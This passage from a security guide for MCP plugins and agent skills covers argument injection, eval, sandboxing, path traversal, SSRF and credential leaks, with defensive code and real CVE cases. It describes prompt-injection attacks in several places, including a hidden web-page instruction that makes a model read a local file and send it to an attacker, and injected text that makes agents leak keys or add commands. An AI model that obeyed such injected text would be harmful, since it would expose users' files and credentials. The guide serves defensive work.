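Passing arguments as a list avoids the shell, but the program being called still interprets them. Most command-line programs treat an argument that starts with a dash as an option. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* (January 2026) shows how harmful this can be.

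The server's git_diff tool compares versions of files. It takes a target, which is meant to be the name of a version, and passes it to git as a separate argument. But git has an option that writes the comparison to a file of the caller's choice. A caller who sent this option as the target could overwrite any file the server could write to, usually leaving it empty because most such comparisons produce no output. Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking service, lists the flaw under CWE-88, the category for argument injection.

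*CVE-2025-68144* (2025), in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records the same fault in git_checkout and describes the repair. The server now rejects any target that begins with a dash, and uses git to check that the target names a real version before running the command. A double dash, which marks the end of the options in many programs, wouldn't work here because git uses it to separate versions from file names. If the argument is a file name, a plugin can put the full path of a fixed folder in front of it. If fetch_attachment passed a seller's file to an image converter this way, the argument would always begin with a slash.

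Cyata reported two more flaws in the server. The git_init tool could create a repository in any folder (CVE-2025-68143). The server also ignored a setting that should have limited it to one repository, as OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) confirms.

Cyata's researchers ran code by combining git_init with a separate tool that writes files. A repository can contain settings that make git run commands as it adds files. They created a repository, used the file-writing tool to add such a setting, and called git_add. This attack needs no argument that begins with a dash, so the repair to git_diff would not have stopped it. Developers whose plugins start other programs also have to consider which configuration files those programs read and who can write to them.

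Anthropic initially classed Cyata's June 2025 report as informative only. It accepted the report in September, after a second one showed file overwriting and code execution, and fixed the flaws in December. INCIBE and OSV give the repaired version as 2025.12.17, while Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) give 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safe choice. On version 4 of the standard severity scale, INCIBE rates the git_diff flaw 6.3 out of 10 and OSV rates the ignored setting 6.4. The Hacker News swaps the two scores.

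### Program code that a plugin evaluates

Suppose the shop wants a tool that works out partial refunds. The quickest way to write one is to have the model send a formula, which the tool passes to Python's eval function to run as code. The tool then accepts any Python expression, including one that reads files or starts programs. Parameters can't help, because the whole argument is code.

A plugin can prevent its arguments from being run as code by keeping the operation in fixed code and accepting only the inputs. The shop needs only a partial_refund function that takes a price and a percentage. A more general calculator could offer a list of named operations. If the text is only supposed to be data, the plugin can use an ordinary data parser.

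LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, had several flaws of this type in 2023. Its math tool had the model turn a question into Python code and then ran it, so a prompt could make the tool run any code (CVE-2023-29374). Another component ran SQL that the model had written (CVE-2023-32785). NVIDIA's researchers described both flaws that August. By then, LangChain's developers had switched the math tool to numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. But numexpr also passed text to eval, which led to another vulnerability record the same year (CVE-2023-39631). Developers who replace eval with a library need to check how the library reads its input.

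### Confining plugins that must run code

Data-analysis tools, test runners and coding agents' terminals exist to run code. Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run commands. The developer of such a tool has to assume that some of the code will be hostile and restrict what that code can reach.

Suppose the shop's staff have a run_analysis tool, for which the model writes Python to summarize refunds. The plugin could run each job in a Docker container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the files and network:

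```bash
docker run --rm -i \
  --network none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 256m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/refunds.csv,dst=/data/refunds.csv,readonly \
  refund-analysis python3 -
```

The plugin sends the model's code to the container as input and reads back what the code prints. The job runs under a separate account with no special rights and has no network connection. It can read one file of refunds, from which the shop should already have removed names and addresses. It can write only to a small temporary folder, which disappears with the container. The limits on memory, processor use and number of processes stop a faulty job from overloading the machine. Docker has no setting here that ends a job after a fixed time, so the plugin has to stop the container itself,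 perhaps after 30 seconds. The plugin also has to cap the length of the output.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends similar treatment for any plugin that runs on a user's own computer. Clients should start the plugin in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let the user grant access to a particular folder or the network when the plugin needs it. The guidance suggests containers, chroot and application sandboxes, which differ in strength. Chroot only changes which folder a program sees as the top of the file system, and a program with administrator rights can escape it. Containers are stronger, but they share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

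A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. An attacker who exploited the bytebot flaw would be confined to the container but could use everything on that desktop, including any signed-in accounts. Hostile code in the shop's run_analysis tool cannot send the refunds file anywhere, but it can produce false totals or print text that steers the model once the output returns to its context. If the model can also send email, that text could induce it to send out the refund data. A sandbox around one plugin does not control what the model does with another, which is why Cyata advises checking which MCP servers run together.

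### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

An MCP server can run on a remote machine or on the same machine as the client. The client usually starts a local server with a command from its configuration and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). In April 2026, the company OX Security argued that this launch step is a design flaw in MCP.

The official MCP development kits run whatever command an application gives them. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the application receives an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this an architectural decision that every developer who builds on the kits inherits unknowingly. The company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes some of the cases.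 LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, let anyone who could reach its settings page add a local server without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the AI agent add an entry to the MCP configuration file, and the editor then ran the new command without asking the user.

OX proposed that developers list the permitted commands in advance, or at least set a flag acknowledging that their application runs arbitrary ones. According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, calling the behavior expected and the design a secure default, and held developers responsible for sanitizing input. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic did revise its security guidance, which now recommends using MCP adapters "with caution".

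Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, so the project's own documents now matter as much as the company's reply. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* does not mention OX, but it sets out the maintainers' position. A client that starts a local server lets it run code, and the development kit does not protect either from the other. The policy states that the "SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves.

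The maintainers place the safeguards in the application. Delimarsky (2025) proposed a consent rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* months before OX's report, and the project adopted it for clients that offer one-click installation of local servers. Such a client must show the user the exact command, with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. Delimarsky concedes that users may still approve a malicious command, and that an attacker can make one look legitimate. The project's guidance also recommends sandboxing but does not require it.

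The two sides are partly describing different situations. The security policy covers attacks between a client and a server, and the maintainers' position on those is hard to fault, because running a program means trusting it. In LangFlow's case, the command came from a third party, a visitor to a website, and ran on someone else's machine. A consent dialog wouldn't help there, because the attacker would be the one approving the command. The application can distinguish a visitor's command from an administrator's, which the development kit can't do.

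OX's figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are also a better measure of how far the code has spread than of how many applications let outsiders choose the command. An application that always starts the same program contains the same launch code but gives an attacker nothing to control. The six live platforms are stronger evidence because they show that developers do let outsiders choose the command. A warning in the development kit would probably have prevented some of these cases.

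A list of permitted programs would have helped less than one might expect. Flowise, another tool for building AI agents, already had such a list and also removed special characters. OX got past both checks in one step because the list included npx, which runs JavaScript packages and has an option for running any command. As with git_diff, nobody had restricted the program's options. According to longform.social, the agent framework Upsonic had the same weakness.

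The shop can handle launch commands the same way it handles the sort columns in find_orders. Staff choose a plugin by name, and fixed code looks up the full command, including every argument. The server has to enforce this. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections in its interface. But when OX's researchers altered the outgoing request to specify a local connection, Letta's production server ran their command.

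## Restricting the files and web addresses a plugin can reach

A file name or web address can do harm without running as code, because a program that accepts one will open whatever it points to. The order-support plugin's fetch_attachment tool handles both. Some attachments are files that customers and sellers uploaded to the shop's server. Others are photographs on sellers' websites, which the tool downloads from a link when the model calls it. An attacker who controls the file name may be able to read the shop's private files, and one who controls the link may be able to send requests into the shop's private network.

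### How a file name leads out of its folder

Suppose the shop keeps each order's files in a separate folder, such as /srv/attachments/10428831. The simplest version of fetch_attachment appends the file name in the call to this folder's path and opens the file, which works for photo.jpg.

In a path, two dots stand for the folder one level up. In path traversal, a file name starts with several of these segments to climb out of the order's folder, and the rest of the name can then lead down to another file, perhaps the plugin's own settings. An absolute path, which starts at the top of the file system, can reach such a file more directly. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* warns that Python discards the folder when it joins one to an absolute path.

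Searching the name for two dots is a poor defence. It rejects harmless names, such as a file called "1.0..2.0", and it misses absolute paths. It also misses symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to another location. The path to a link can lie entirely inside the permitted folder while the file it opens lies elsewhere. Nothing in the path's text reveals this, so the plugin has to ask the operating system where the path really leads:

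```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/srv/attachments").resolve()

def read_attachment(order_id, name):
    base = ROOT / order_id
    target = (base / name).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(base):
        raise ValueError("This attachment is not available.")
    return target.read_bytes()
```

Before this function runs, the plugin checks that order_id has eight digits and belongs to the customer. The resolve call processes any parent-folder segments, follows any links and returns the real path. The function then tests whether that path is inside the order's folder.

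The test compares whole folder names. Suppose staff keep fraud notes in a neighbouring folder called 10428831-internal. Its path begins with the same characters as the path of the customer's folder, so a test that compared only those characters would let the customer read the notes.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server

Anthropic's Filesystem server lets a model read and write files in folders permitted by whoever sets it up. Before each operation, the server normalized the requested path and checked whether it began with the path of a permitted folder. Beber explains in *EscapeRoute* that this check was flawed (CVE-2025-53110) because permission for a folder called allow_dir also covered a neighbouring folder called allow_dir_sensitive_credentials.

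The second flaw (CVE-2025-53109) is more instructive, because the server did check for symbolic links. It resolved the real path, compared it with the permitted folders and raised an error if the target lay outside them. New files have no real path until the server creates them, so an error handler checked their parent folder instead. But the handler caught every error, including the one raised by the link check. It then checked the folder containing the link, found it acceptable and returned the original path. If the handler had caught only missing-file errors, the server would still have rejected the link.

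In Beber's demonstration, a user with few rights created a link to the file that controls administrator access, and Claude, running for a more privileged user, read the file through that link. Beber also used a link to write a macOS startup file, which opened Calculator at the next login but could have run a harmful program instead.

The attacker in this demonstration created the links from an account they already had on the computer. According to Beber's list, the server's tools can create files and folders but not links. An attacker who relied on prompt injection alone would need another way to create a link, such as an archive that the user unpacks. The prefix flaw can be exploited without a link if a neighbouring folder's name starts with the allowed folder's name.

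The server returned the contents of the unauthorized folder before Claude checked its list of permitted folders and remarked that the access might be a security vulnerability.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released the fix, version 2025.7.1, on 1 July. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), in the US government's vulnerability database, rates the link flaw 7.3 out of 10, and OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) gives the prefix flaw the same score.

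### The gap between checking a path and opening it

The MCP development kit for Python includes a function, safe_join, so developers don't have to write the check themselves. The function resolves the path, checks that it stays inside the allowed folder, and rejects absolute paths and null bytes (invisible characters that can confuse file operations). But Model Context Protocol notes that the check is valid only at the moment it runs. If someone replaces a folder with a link after the check but before the plugin opens the file, the plugin follows the link.

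The kit's documentation suggests opening files with the O_NOFOLLOW option or using the operating system's own confinement features. On Linux, O_NOFOLLOW refuses a symbolic link only in the last part of the path, so it still follows a link that has replaced a folder higher up.

A more complete fix makes the check part of opening the file. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes one called os.Root, for the programming language Go. The program opens the permitted folder, keeps it open, and opens every file relative to it. os.Root refuses any path segment or link that would lead outside the folder, but links that stay inside still work. os.Root does not block mount points, which attach another part of the file system inside the folder, but creating these requires administrator rights.

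Neil notes that the file functions in Node.js, which the Filesystem server runs on, lack the system calls that os.Root relies on. A developer can instead run the plugin in a container that holds only the permitted folder, so that a link cannot reach any other folder on the host. The NSA recommends denying a running server access to any file system it does not need.

The gap matters only if an attacker can change the folder while the plugin is running. In the shop, sellers upload files through a form that stores each one under a new name, so they can't create links. They could if the shop began to unpack archives for them. An archive can contain a link followed by a file whose path runs through that link, and an unpacking program may then write the file outside the folder.

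### How a photograph's address reaches the private network

Attachments that are links create a different risk because the plugin runs on a server inside the shop's network. From there it can reach services that outsiders cannot, such as a stock administration page or a database on the same machine, and some of these accept any internal request without a password. If a seller enters the address of such a service as the location of a photograph, fetch_attachment will contact it on the seller's behalf. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), the same danger that web references in a tool's schema create for a host.

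The plugin returns the reply to the model, so the seller doesn't automatically receive it. But some requests do harm even if the seller never sees the reply, for example by triggering a restart. Error messages can also reveal which machines exist. If the reply reaches the model along with an injected instruction, the model may pass the reply on.

The most valuable target is often the cloud provider's metadata service. A virtual machine uses it to look up facts about itself, and it can also provide temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. On the large cloud platforms, the service is at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the machine itself. With IMDSv1, the older version from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a single ordinary web request is enough to obtain the credentials. IMDSv2 first requires a token, and a tool that only downloads pages cannot send the type of request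 needed to get one. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that most machines on AWS still rely on IMDSv1.

The shop can avoid most of this by removing the web address from the tool call. It could download each photograph once, when the seller submits it, on a machine with no access to the internal network. The tool would then need only an order number and a file name. A plugin that is meant to read web pages can't do this, so its developer has to control where each request goes.

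### Checks on the address

The Model Context Protocol's guidance on SSRF covers malicious servers that give a client false addresses during login. It requires clients that run on a server to consider this risk, but only recommends the individual measures against it. Those measures work equally well for a plugin that fetches addresses.

An allowlist of hosts is the strictest way to restrict web addresses. The plugin extracts the host name from the address and accepts the address only if that name exactly matches one on the list. It has to use a proper URL parser, because an address can contain a user name before the host, and an attacker can put a permitted host name there to get past a simple text search.

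An allowlist depends on trusting the owners of the listed hosts. For fetch_attachment, the listed hosts are the sellers' websites. Each seller controls which IP address its host name points to, so a dishonest seller can point it to a machine inside the shop's network. A permitted site may also redirect requests to a host that isn't on the list. A tool that has to read any page the user mentions can't use an allowlist.

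Requiring HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, excludes local file addresses, the metadata service, and the many internal tools that use plain HTTP. It also hampers a dishonest seller who points their host name at an internal machine, because that machine will not normally have a certificate matching the name. But some internal services have valid certificates under their own names, and an attacker can request those directly. Even a failed connection may reveal that a machine exists.

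The plugin can also refuse private and reserved addresses. These include the ranges that begin with 10 and 192.168, the loopback addresses that a machine uses to contact itself, and the link-local range that contains the metadata service. Model Context Protocol advises against writing this check by hand, because the same address can be written in octal, in hexadecimal or inside an IPv6 address, and home-made parsers often miss these forms. A maintained library handles this parsing. By default, for example, the library described in Nette's *SSRF Protection* permits only HTTPS on its usual port and refuses private, loopback and link-local addresses.

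A library protects a plugin only if the plugin calls it correctly. *CVE Vulnerability Report* describes a plugin that passed a full web address to a function that takes only the host. As a result, the function never identified an address as private, and the plugin blocked nothing. A test that checked whether the plugin refused a private address would have exposed the mistake. Even a correct check misses internal services that have public addresses and rely on a firewall to block outside access.

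### Markdownify's first repair

Markdownify is an open-source MCP server that converts web pages and other documents to Markdown. On 28 May 2025, the security company Snyk disclosed an SSRF flaw in three of Markdownify's tools, which fetched web pages, Bing search results and YouTube pages (CVE-2025-5276). The web page tool checked only that the address was not empty.

Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) also shows that a web page, rather than the user, can supply the address. The page in its example contained hidden instructions for the model to read a file on the user's computer with another Markdownify tool, add the contents to an address belonging to the attacker, and fetch that address without asking for approval. A user who wanted only a summary of the page could end up sending the file's contents to the attacker.

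For web pages, the first repair required the address to use HTTP or HTTPS and used a library to check whether the host was a private address. The section on defences above includes both rules but does not permit plain HTTP. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* that a user soon called the check minimal and pointed out that it inherited every known way around the library, which is why they call the change a mitigation rather than a fix.

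In December 2025 a second vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025), showed that the critic was right. It described two ways around the fix. The library recognized private addresses written as numbers, but the code never looked up the number behind a host name, so even "localhost", the standard name for the machine itself, got through. The code also followed redirects without checking where they led.

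The records differ on which versions are safe. GCVE (2025) lists the original flaw as affecting versions before 1.0.0. INCIBE lists the bypass as affecting version 0.0.2 and earlier, but Snyk lists no fixed version for the bypass. A team that upgrades to 1.0.0 may clear the warning for the original flaw and still be exposed to the bypass, so it should run its own tests of host names and redirects.

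Other developers have repeated the error. In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) recorded it in the web-reading tool of an MCP server for the search engine SearXNG. The tool checked the host name against a list of private names and addresses without looking up the IP address, so an attacker could get past the check with a domain that pointed to an internal machine.

### Redirects and host names that change

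Most web libraries follow redirects automatically, so a seller's website can pass every check and then redirect the plugin's request for a photograph to the metadata service. The plugin should turn off automatic redirects, run all the checks on each new address before following it, and limit the number of redirects.

Looking up each host name and checking the resulting address closes the gap in Markdownify's repair but leaves a smaller one. The plugin usually looks up the name once for the check, and the web library looks it up again to connect. An attacker who runs the domain can return a public address the first time and a private one the second. This attack is called DNS rebinding, after the Domain Name System, which translates names into addresses. The developer acknowledges this gap in the notes in LM Studio's *src / util / urlGuard.ts*, the address checker of a fetch plugin, and describes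 the existing checks as enough to stop simple tricks but "NOT a hardened sandbox".

The fix is to look up the host name once and connect to the address that passed the check. *Safe Fetch MCP Server* describes a small plugin that looks up the name, checks every address returned (a name can have several), and connects only to one it has checked. If the site redirects the request, the plugin repeats these steps for the new URL. It must still send the original host name, because the website uses it to select the right page and certificate.

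Fixing the address protects only requests that pass through this code. If the plugin opens the page in an automated browser, the browser will automatically fetch the page's images and scripts from any address the page contains. A document converter may do the same. The developer can try to intercept all of these requests, but missing one can let an attacker reach a forbidden address.

### Outgoing proxies

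An outgoing proxy enforces the rule outside the plugin. It is a separate program that makes web requests on the plugin's behalf and refuses forbidden ones. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy such as Squid or tinyproxy, set up with the specific addresses and types of request that the plugin needs. Model Context Protocol suggests Smokescreen, which blocks requests to internal addresses. For fetch_attachment, the main rules in Squid could look like this:

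```
acl internal dst 10.0.0.0/8 127.0.0.0/8 169.254.0.0/16
acl internal dst 172.16.0.0/12 192.168.0.0/16
acl internal dst ::1 fc00::/7 fe80::/10
acl photo_hosts dstdomain photos.example.com images.example.net
acl https_port port 443
acl tunnel method CONNECT

http_access deny internal
http_access allow tunnel photo_hosts https_port
http_access deny all
```

The first rule refuses any host whose address is in an internal range, even if its name is on the list of photograph hosts. The second permits encrypted connections to the listed hosts, and the last refuses everything else. The address check belongs in the proxy because the proxy looks up the host name and makes the connection. A check in the plugin would use a separate lookup, which might return a different address.

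The proxy works only if the plugin can't bypass it. The shop's firewall has to block all other outgoing connections from the plugin, including those to the metadata service. Requests from the plugin to its own machine never reach the network, so a firewall elsewhere won't stop them. Running the plugin in its own container helps, because "localhost" then refers to the container rather than the host machine.

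HTTPS normally hides everything in the address except the host name from the proxy. The proxy can therefore permit a seller's website but can't limit access to one folder on it, unless the shop lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. The proxy also can't stop data from leaving through a permitted host. If hostile text causes the model to put a customer's details into a link to a dishonest seller's website, the request complies with every rule above. To prevent this, fetch_attachment should accept only the number of a stored link, so the model never writes the address.

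### MarkItDown and the question of who chooses the address

Microsoft's MarkItDown, which converts documents to Markdown, has an MCP server. In January 2026 the security company BlueRock disclosed that this server would fetch any address it received, including those of internal websites and local files. On an AWS machine with IMDSv1, BlueRock could use the server to obtain the machine's cloud credentials. It found the same kind of exposure in many of the more than 7,000 MCP servers it studied.

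Microsoft did not consider this a significant risk. A spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading, in a statement that Petri reproduces, that the scenario "requires a user to deliberately employ the feature" outside its intended design and normal use.

This is reasonable if the user chooses the address and runs the server on their own computer with their own permissions. They get no extra access by asking MarkItDown for a file or an internal page that they could open themselves. They may even want it to fetch internal pages, for example to convert a page from their company's intranet.

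Dismissing a deliberate request as misuse is much less convincing if the server runs on a shared cloud machine. A user there may have no right to the machine's credentials, so the operator has to prevent deliberate requests for them.

The reply also leaves out prompt injection. In Snyk's Markdownify demonstration, the user only had to ask a model to read a web page, and the page's author then chose the addresses. Snyk Labs' *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes how hostile text and a flawed tool can together make a model carry out unsafe actions. The attack may still fail, because the model can ignore the hidden text or the host can ask the user to approve the address. But neither safeguard is part of the server that BlueRock examined, and a user who approves dozens of requests a day may not notice one unfamiliar address.

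LM Studio's address checker has an option that permits private addresses, for users who want to read their intranet. If the shop's staff need such a tool, the shop should instead list specific internal hosts in its configuration, where neither a web page nor the model can change them. Permitting all private addresses would also let the tool reach the stock administration page and, if the option covers link-local addresses, the metadata service.

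## Keeping credentials out of code, logs and the model's context

The order-support plugin needs a password for the order database and a key for the payment service. Anyone who copies the payment key can send refund requests directly to the service, bypassing issue_refund and the plugin's checks on amounts and owners. The shop therefore has to control everywhere a copy of the key can end up.

### Where copies of a key collect

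| Place | How the key gets there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A developer types it into the program | Everyone with access to the repository or its old versions; everyone who installs a published plugin |
| Configuration file | A user follows a setup guide | Programs running under the user's account; other accounts if the file's permissions allow it; backup services |
| Environment variable | The host sets it when starting the plugin | The plugin, programs it starts, administrators, and usually other programs under the same account |
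| Command line | The host passes it as an argument | Often every account on the machine, through the list of running processes |
| Log | The plugin records a whole request or its settings | Staff and outside services that collect logs |
| Error text | A library includes the failed request in its message | Whoever receives the error, possibly the model and the user |
| Tool result | The plugin or the service returns it with other data | The host and the model |
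| Conversation | The user pastes it, or a tool result contains it | The user, the model's provider, anyone who can open saved chats, and any plugin to which the model passes it |

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes several of these copies on ordinary computers. On macOS, Claude Desktop kept its settings, including any plugin keys, in a file that every account on the computer could read. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved conversations with the same permissions. A community-made server for the design service Figma accepted the user's token through a tool call and then wrote it to a readable file, so the conversation contained the token too.

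Depending on the computer's settings, other accounts could also change the file that holds the Figma token. An attacker could then replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim would unknowingly save private designs to that account. Tighter file permissions prevent this, but they don't stop malware that runs under the user's own account and searches the places where credentials are usually stored.

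A single machine can also hold many copies of the same key. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected credentials from thousands of computers. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analyzed data from 6,943 of those computers. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and tool caches. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, so the problem isn't limited to laptops.

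### How a debugging line discloses a key

Keeping keys out of source code and logs is long-standing advice for any application. Plugins also need to keep them out of the model's context, because the model may repeat a key in its answer or copy it into the arguments of a later tool call. An attacker who can inject instructions can tell the model to do either, without needing another flaw in the code.

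Suppose the developer of issue_refund is trying to find out why the payment service rejects a request, and adds a print line:

```python
def request_refund(order_id, amount):
    headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]}
    print("refund request:", order_id, amount, headers)
    ...
```

On the developer's own machine, the text appears in a terminal that only the developer sees. But if the shop packages this code as an agent skill, the agent framework adds everything the script prints to the model's context, because such scripts normally return their results by printing them. A customer who asks what the refund script printed may then receive the key.

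A local MCP server is less exposed to this mistake. Its standard output carries the protocol's messages, so developers usually send debugging text to the separate error stream. The host may save that stream in a log file, where anyone who can read the log can still see the key.

Users can also put a key into the context by pasting it into the chat, and some plugins have asked them to. Model Context Protocol's *URL Mode Elicitation*, which proposed a safer method, says that servers had resorted to requesting API keys through forms inside the client. Since November 2025, a server has been able to ask the client to open a web page in the user's browser instead. The user enters the key on that page, and the server stores it under the user's identity. The client receives only the user's agreement to open the page. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) now forbids servers from requesting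 passwords, API keys or access tokens through ordinary forms, and from including credentials in the page's address.

Some agents do hold passwords, for example to sign in to websites for their users. The benchmark *CredLeakBench* (October 2026) found that leaks to illegitimate destinations were a consistent failure across seven models. Leaks occurred even when the agent was only monitoring an inbox and the user had never asked it to sign in anywhere. Restrictive instructions reduced leaks partly by making the agents less willing to act. Explicitly verifying the destination worked better, because it could improve both security and the completion of legitimate tasks. If the model never holds the password, ordinary code can do this verification.

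### Leaks in 17,022 agent skills

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often published skills expose credentials. They recorded all 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. Just over half mentioned credentials in their instructions or code. A closer analysis of how each skill handled credentials narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates.

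The researchers ran each candidate skill in a container with a Claude Code agent and fake credentials. Each credential contained a unique marker so that they could trace where it went. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the content it processed. They flagged a skill if at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run showed signs of a leak. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 flagged skills by hand and cleared 907 because their documentation declared the transfer and their function required it.

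The remaining 520 skills, 3.1 percent of the sample, had 1,708 security issues between them. Reviewers judged 83 of these skills malicious and attributed the faults in the other 437 to carelessness. The careless skills had 1,371 issues:

| Careless practice | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printing or logging a credential, or returning it in a response | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing it into code, documentation or settings files | 249 | 107 |
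| Passing it on a command line or in a web address | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving it in temporary files, caches or command histories | 5 | 5 |

The first row accounts for 73.5 percent of these 1,371 issues, which is the paper's headline figure for debug logging, and 59 percent of all 1,708. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones, and the researchers used an injected prompt to confirm that an attacker could get them.

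The abstract also states that 89.6 percent of leaked credentials were immediately exploitable, but that figure is a share of skills. Of the 520 skills, 466 leaked credentials through some channel while running, without special privileges. The other 54 had keys in their files that did not surface at runtime. Chen and colleagues describe the 466 as leaking during normal execution, but 237 of the 520 passed the ordinary runs and failed only when the researchers planted hostile text. To exploit many of these skills, an attacker would first have to get text into the model's input.

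The study may well have missed some leaks, because its detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and stopped tracking a key once the program copied it to another variable. The results also come from a single marketplace. The researchers found signs of AI assistance in 72 percent of the skills with hardcoded keys and conclude that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding keys. That may be true, but if developers now write most skills with AI help, the share would be high among safe skills too.

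After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed the malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6 percent of the cases of hardcoded credentials. But other people had already copied many of the repositories, and deleting a credential from the original does not delete it from the copies. The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

Chen and colleagues want agent frameworks to remove recognizable credentials from printed output before it reaches the model. This would catch many keys with a standard prefix but could miss a database password, which can look like any other word. The skill's developer is better placed to prevent this leak because they know which variable holds the password and can avoid printing it.

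### Letting trusted code attach the key

A safer design keeps the key away from both the model and any code the model can run. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, call it vault-mediated execution. In the shop, a refund would work like this:

1. An administrator stores the payment key in a vault and links it to a named connector, "refunds", along with the payment service's address.
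2. The model calls issue_refund with an order number and an amount.
3. The plugin checks the order and passes the request, with the connector's name, to a separate program called a broker.
4. The broker looks up the address and the key, attaches the key and sends the request.
5. The broker returns the outcome, and the plugin passes it to the model.

The broker's code can be short. This version uses the Python library httpx:

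```python
CONNECTORS = {
    "refunds": ("https://payments.example.com/v1/refunds", "payment-key"),
}

def send(connector, order_id, amount):
    url, secret_name = CONNECTORS[connector]
    key = vault.read(secret_name)
    reply = httpx.post(
        url,
        json={"order_id": order_id, "amount": amount},
        headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {key}"},
        follow_redirects=False,
        timeout=10,
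    )
    if not reply.is_success:
        raise RuntimeError("The refund service did not accept the request.")
    data = reply.json()
    return {"refund_id": data["refund_id"], "status": data["status"]}
```

Neither the model nor the plugin can change the address, and the broker refuses redirects, so hostile text cannot make the broker send the key to another site. The broker returns two named fields instead of the whole reply, in case the payment service repeats the request's headers in a diagnostic message.

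The broker has to run under its own account, and preferably in its own container. If it shared a process with a tool like run_analysis, the model's code could read the key from the process's memory. The broker must also accept requests only from the plugin, or hostile code could skip the plugin's checks and request a refund directly.

### The test of Corvic's vault

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault of this kind. On 27 September 2026, they ran Python code in its sandbox, as an agent would, and tried to find or misdirect the stored keys. They used 16 probes and set the expected result of each in advance.

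The researchers first checked that the sandbox could make an authenticated call, since a sandbox with no network access would pass every other probe. With a GitHub connector, a request for the account's profile succeeded without the code supplying a credential. The researchers then searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations and found no key. The request had no authorization header when the code inspected it before sending, so the vault must have added the key later.

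To check whether the vault would send a key to the wrong place, researchers contacted three public services that repeat back whatever they receive. None of the replies contained the key. OpenAI's API rejected the researchers' requests because the requests carried no credential, and the cloud metadata services did not respond. All 16 probes had the expected result.

The experiments also exposed a configuration error. The vault sent the key for FRED, an economic data service, in a header, but FRED requires it in the URL. The call failed without disclosing anything. Because a vault can protect a key but still send it incorrectly, an administrator has to test each new connector.

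Sixteen probes by the product's own developers are weak evidence that the whole system is secure. They did not test redirects, changing host names or a connected service controlled by an attacker. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored keys or separates one customer's keys from another's. The results do show that code in this sandbox could not find the keys in the usual places, where careless code and simple attacks would look.

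The vault does much less to prevent misuse of the operation itself. If hostile text causes the model to request a refund, the broker attaches the key as usual. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by their own judgment, before and after adding a vault. The score for pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They call the vault "necessary rather than sufficient" and also recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, authorization checks outside the model, and human approval for risky actions. The shop could ask the payment service for a key that can issue refunds but cannot make payments to new accounts.

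A vault also puts many keys in one place. In mid-2024, the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected customers to replace them. GitGuardian found a path traversal flaw in Smithery, a registry that hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token that an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. A company can still monitor one vault more easily than hundreds of configuration files, provided that no single token opens everything in it.

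### Environment variables or a secrets manager

For a plugin that the host starts on the same machine, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends reading credentials from the environment instead of using the protocol's OAuth procedure. This keeps the key out of the source code and works in every common programming language. But the specification does not cover how the key gets into the environment. The host often copies it from a plain-text configuration file, which exposes the key to anyone who can read the file.

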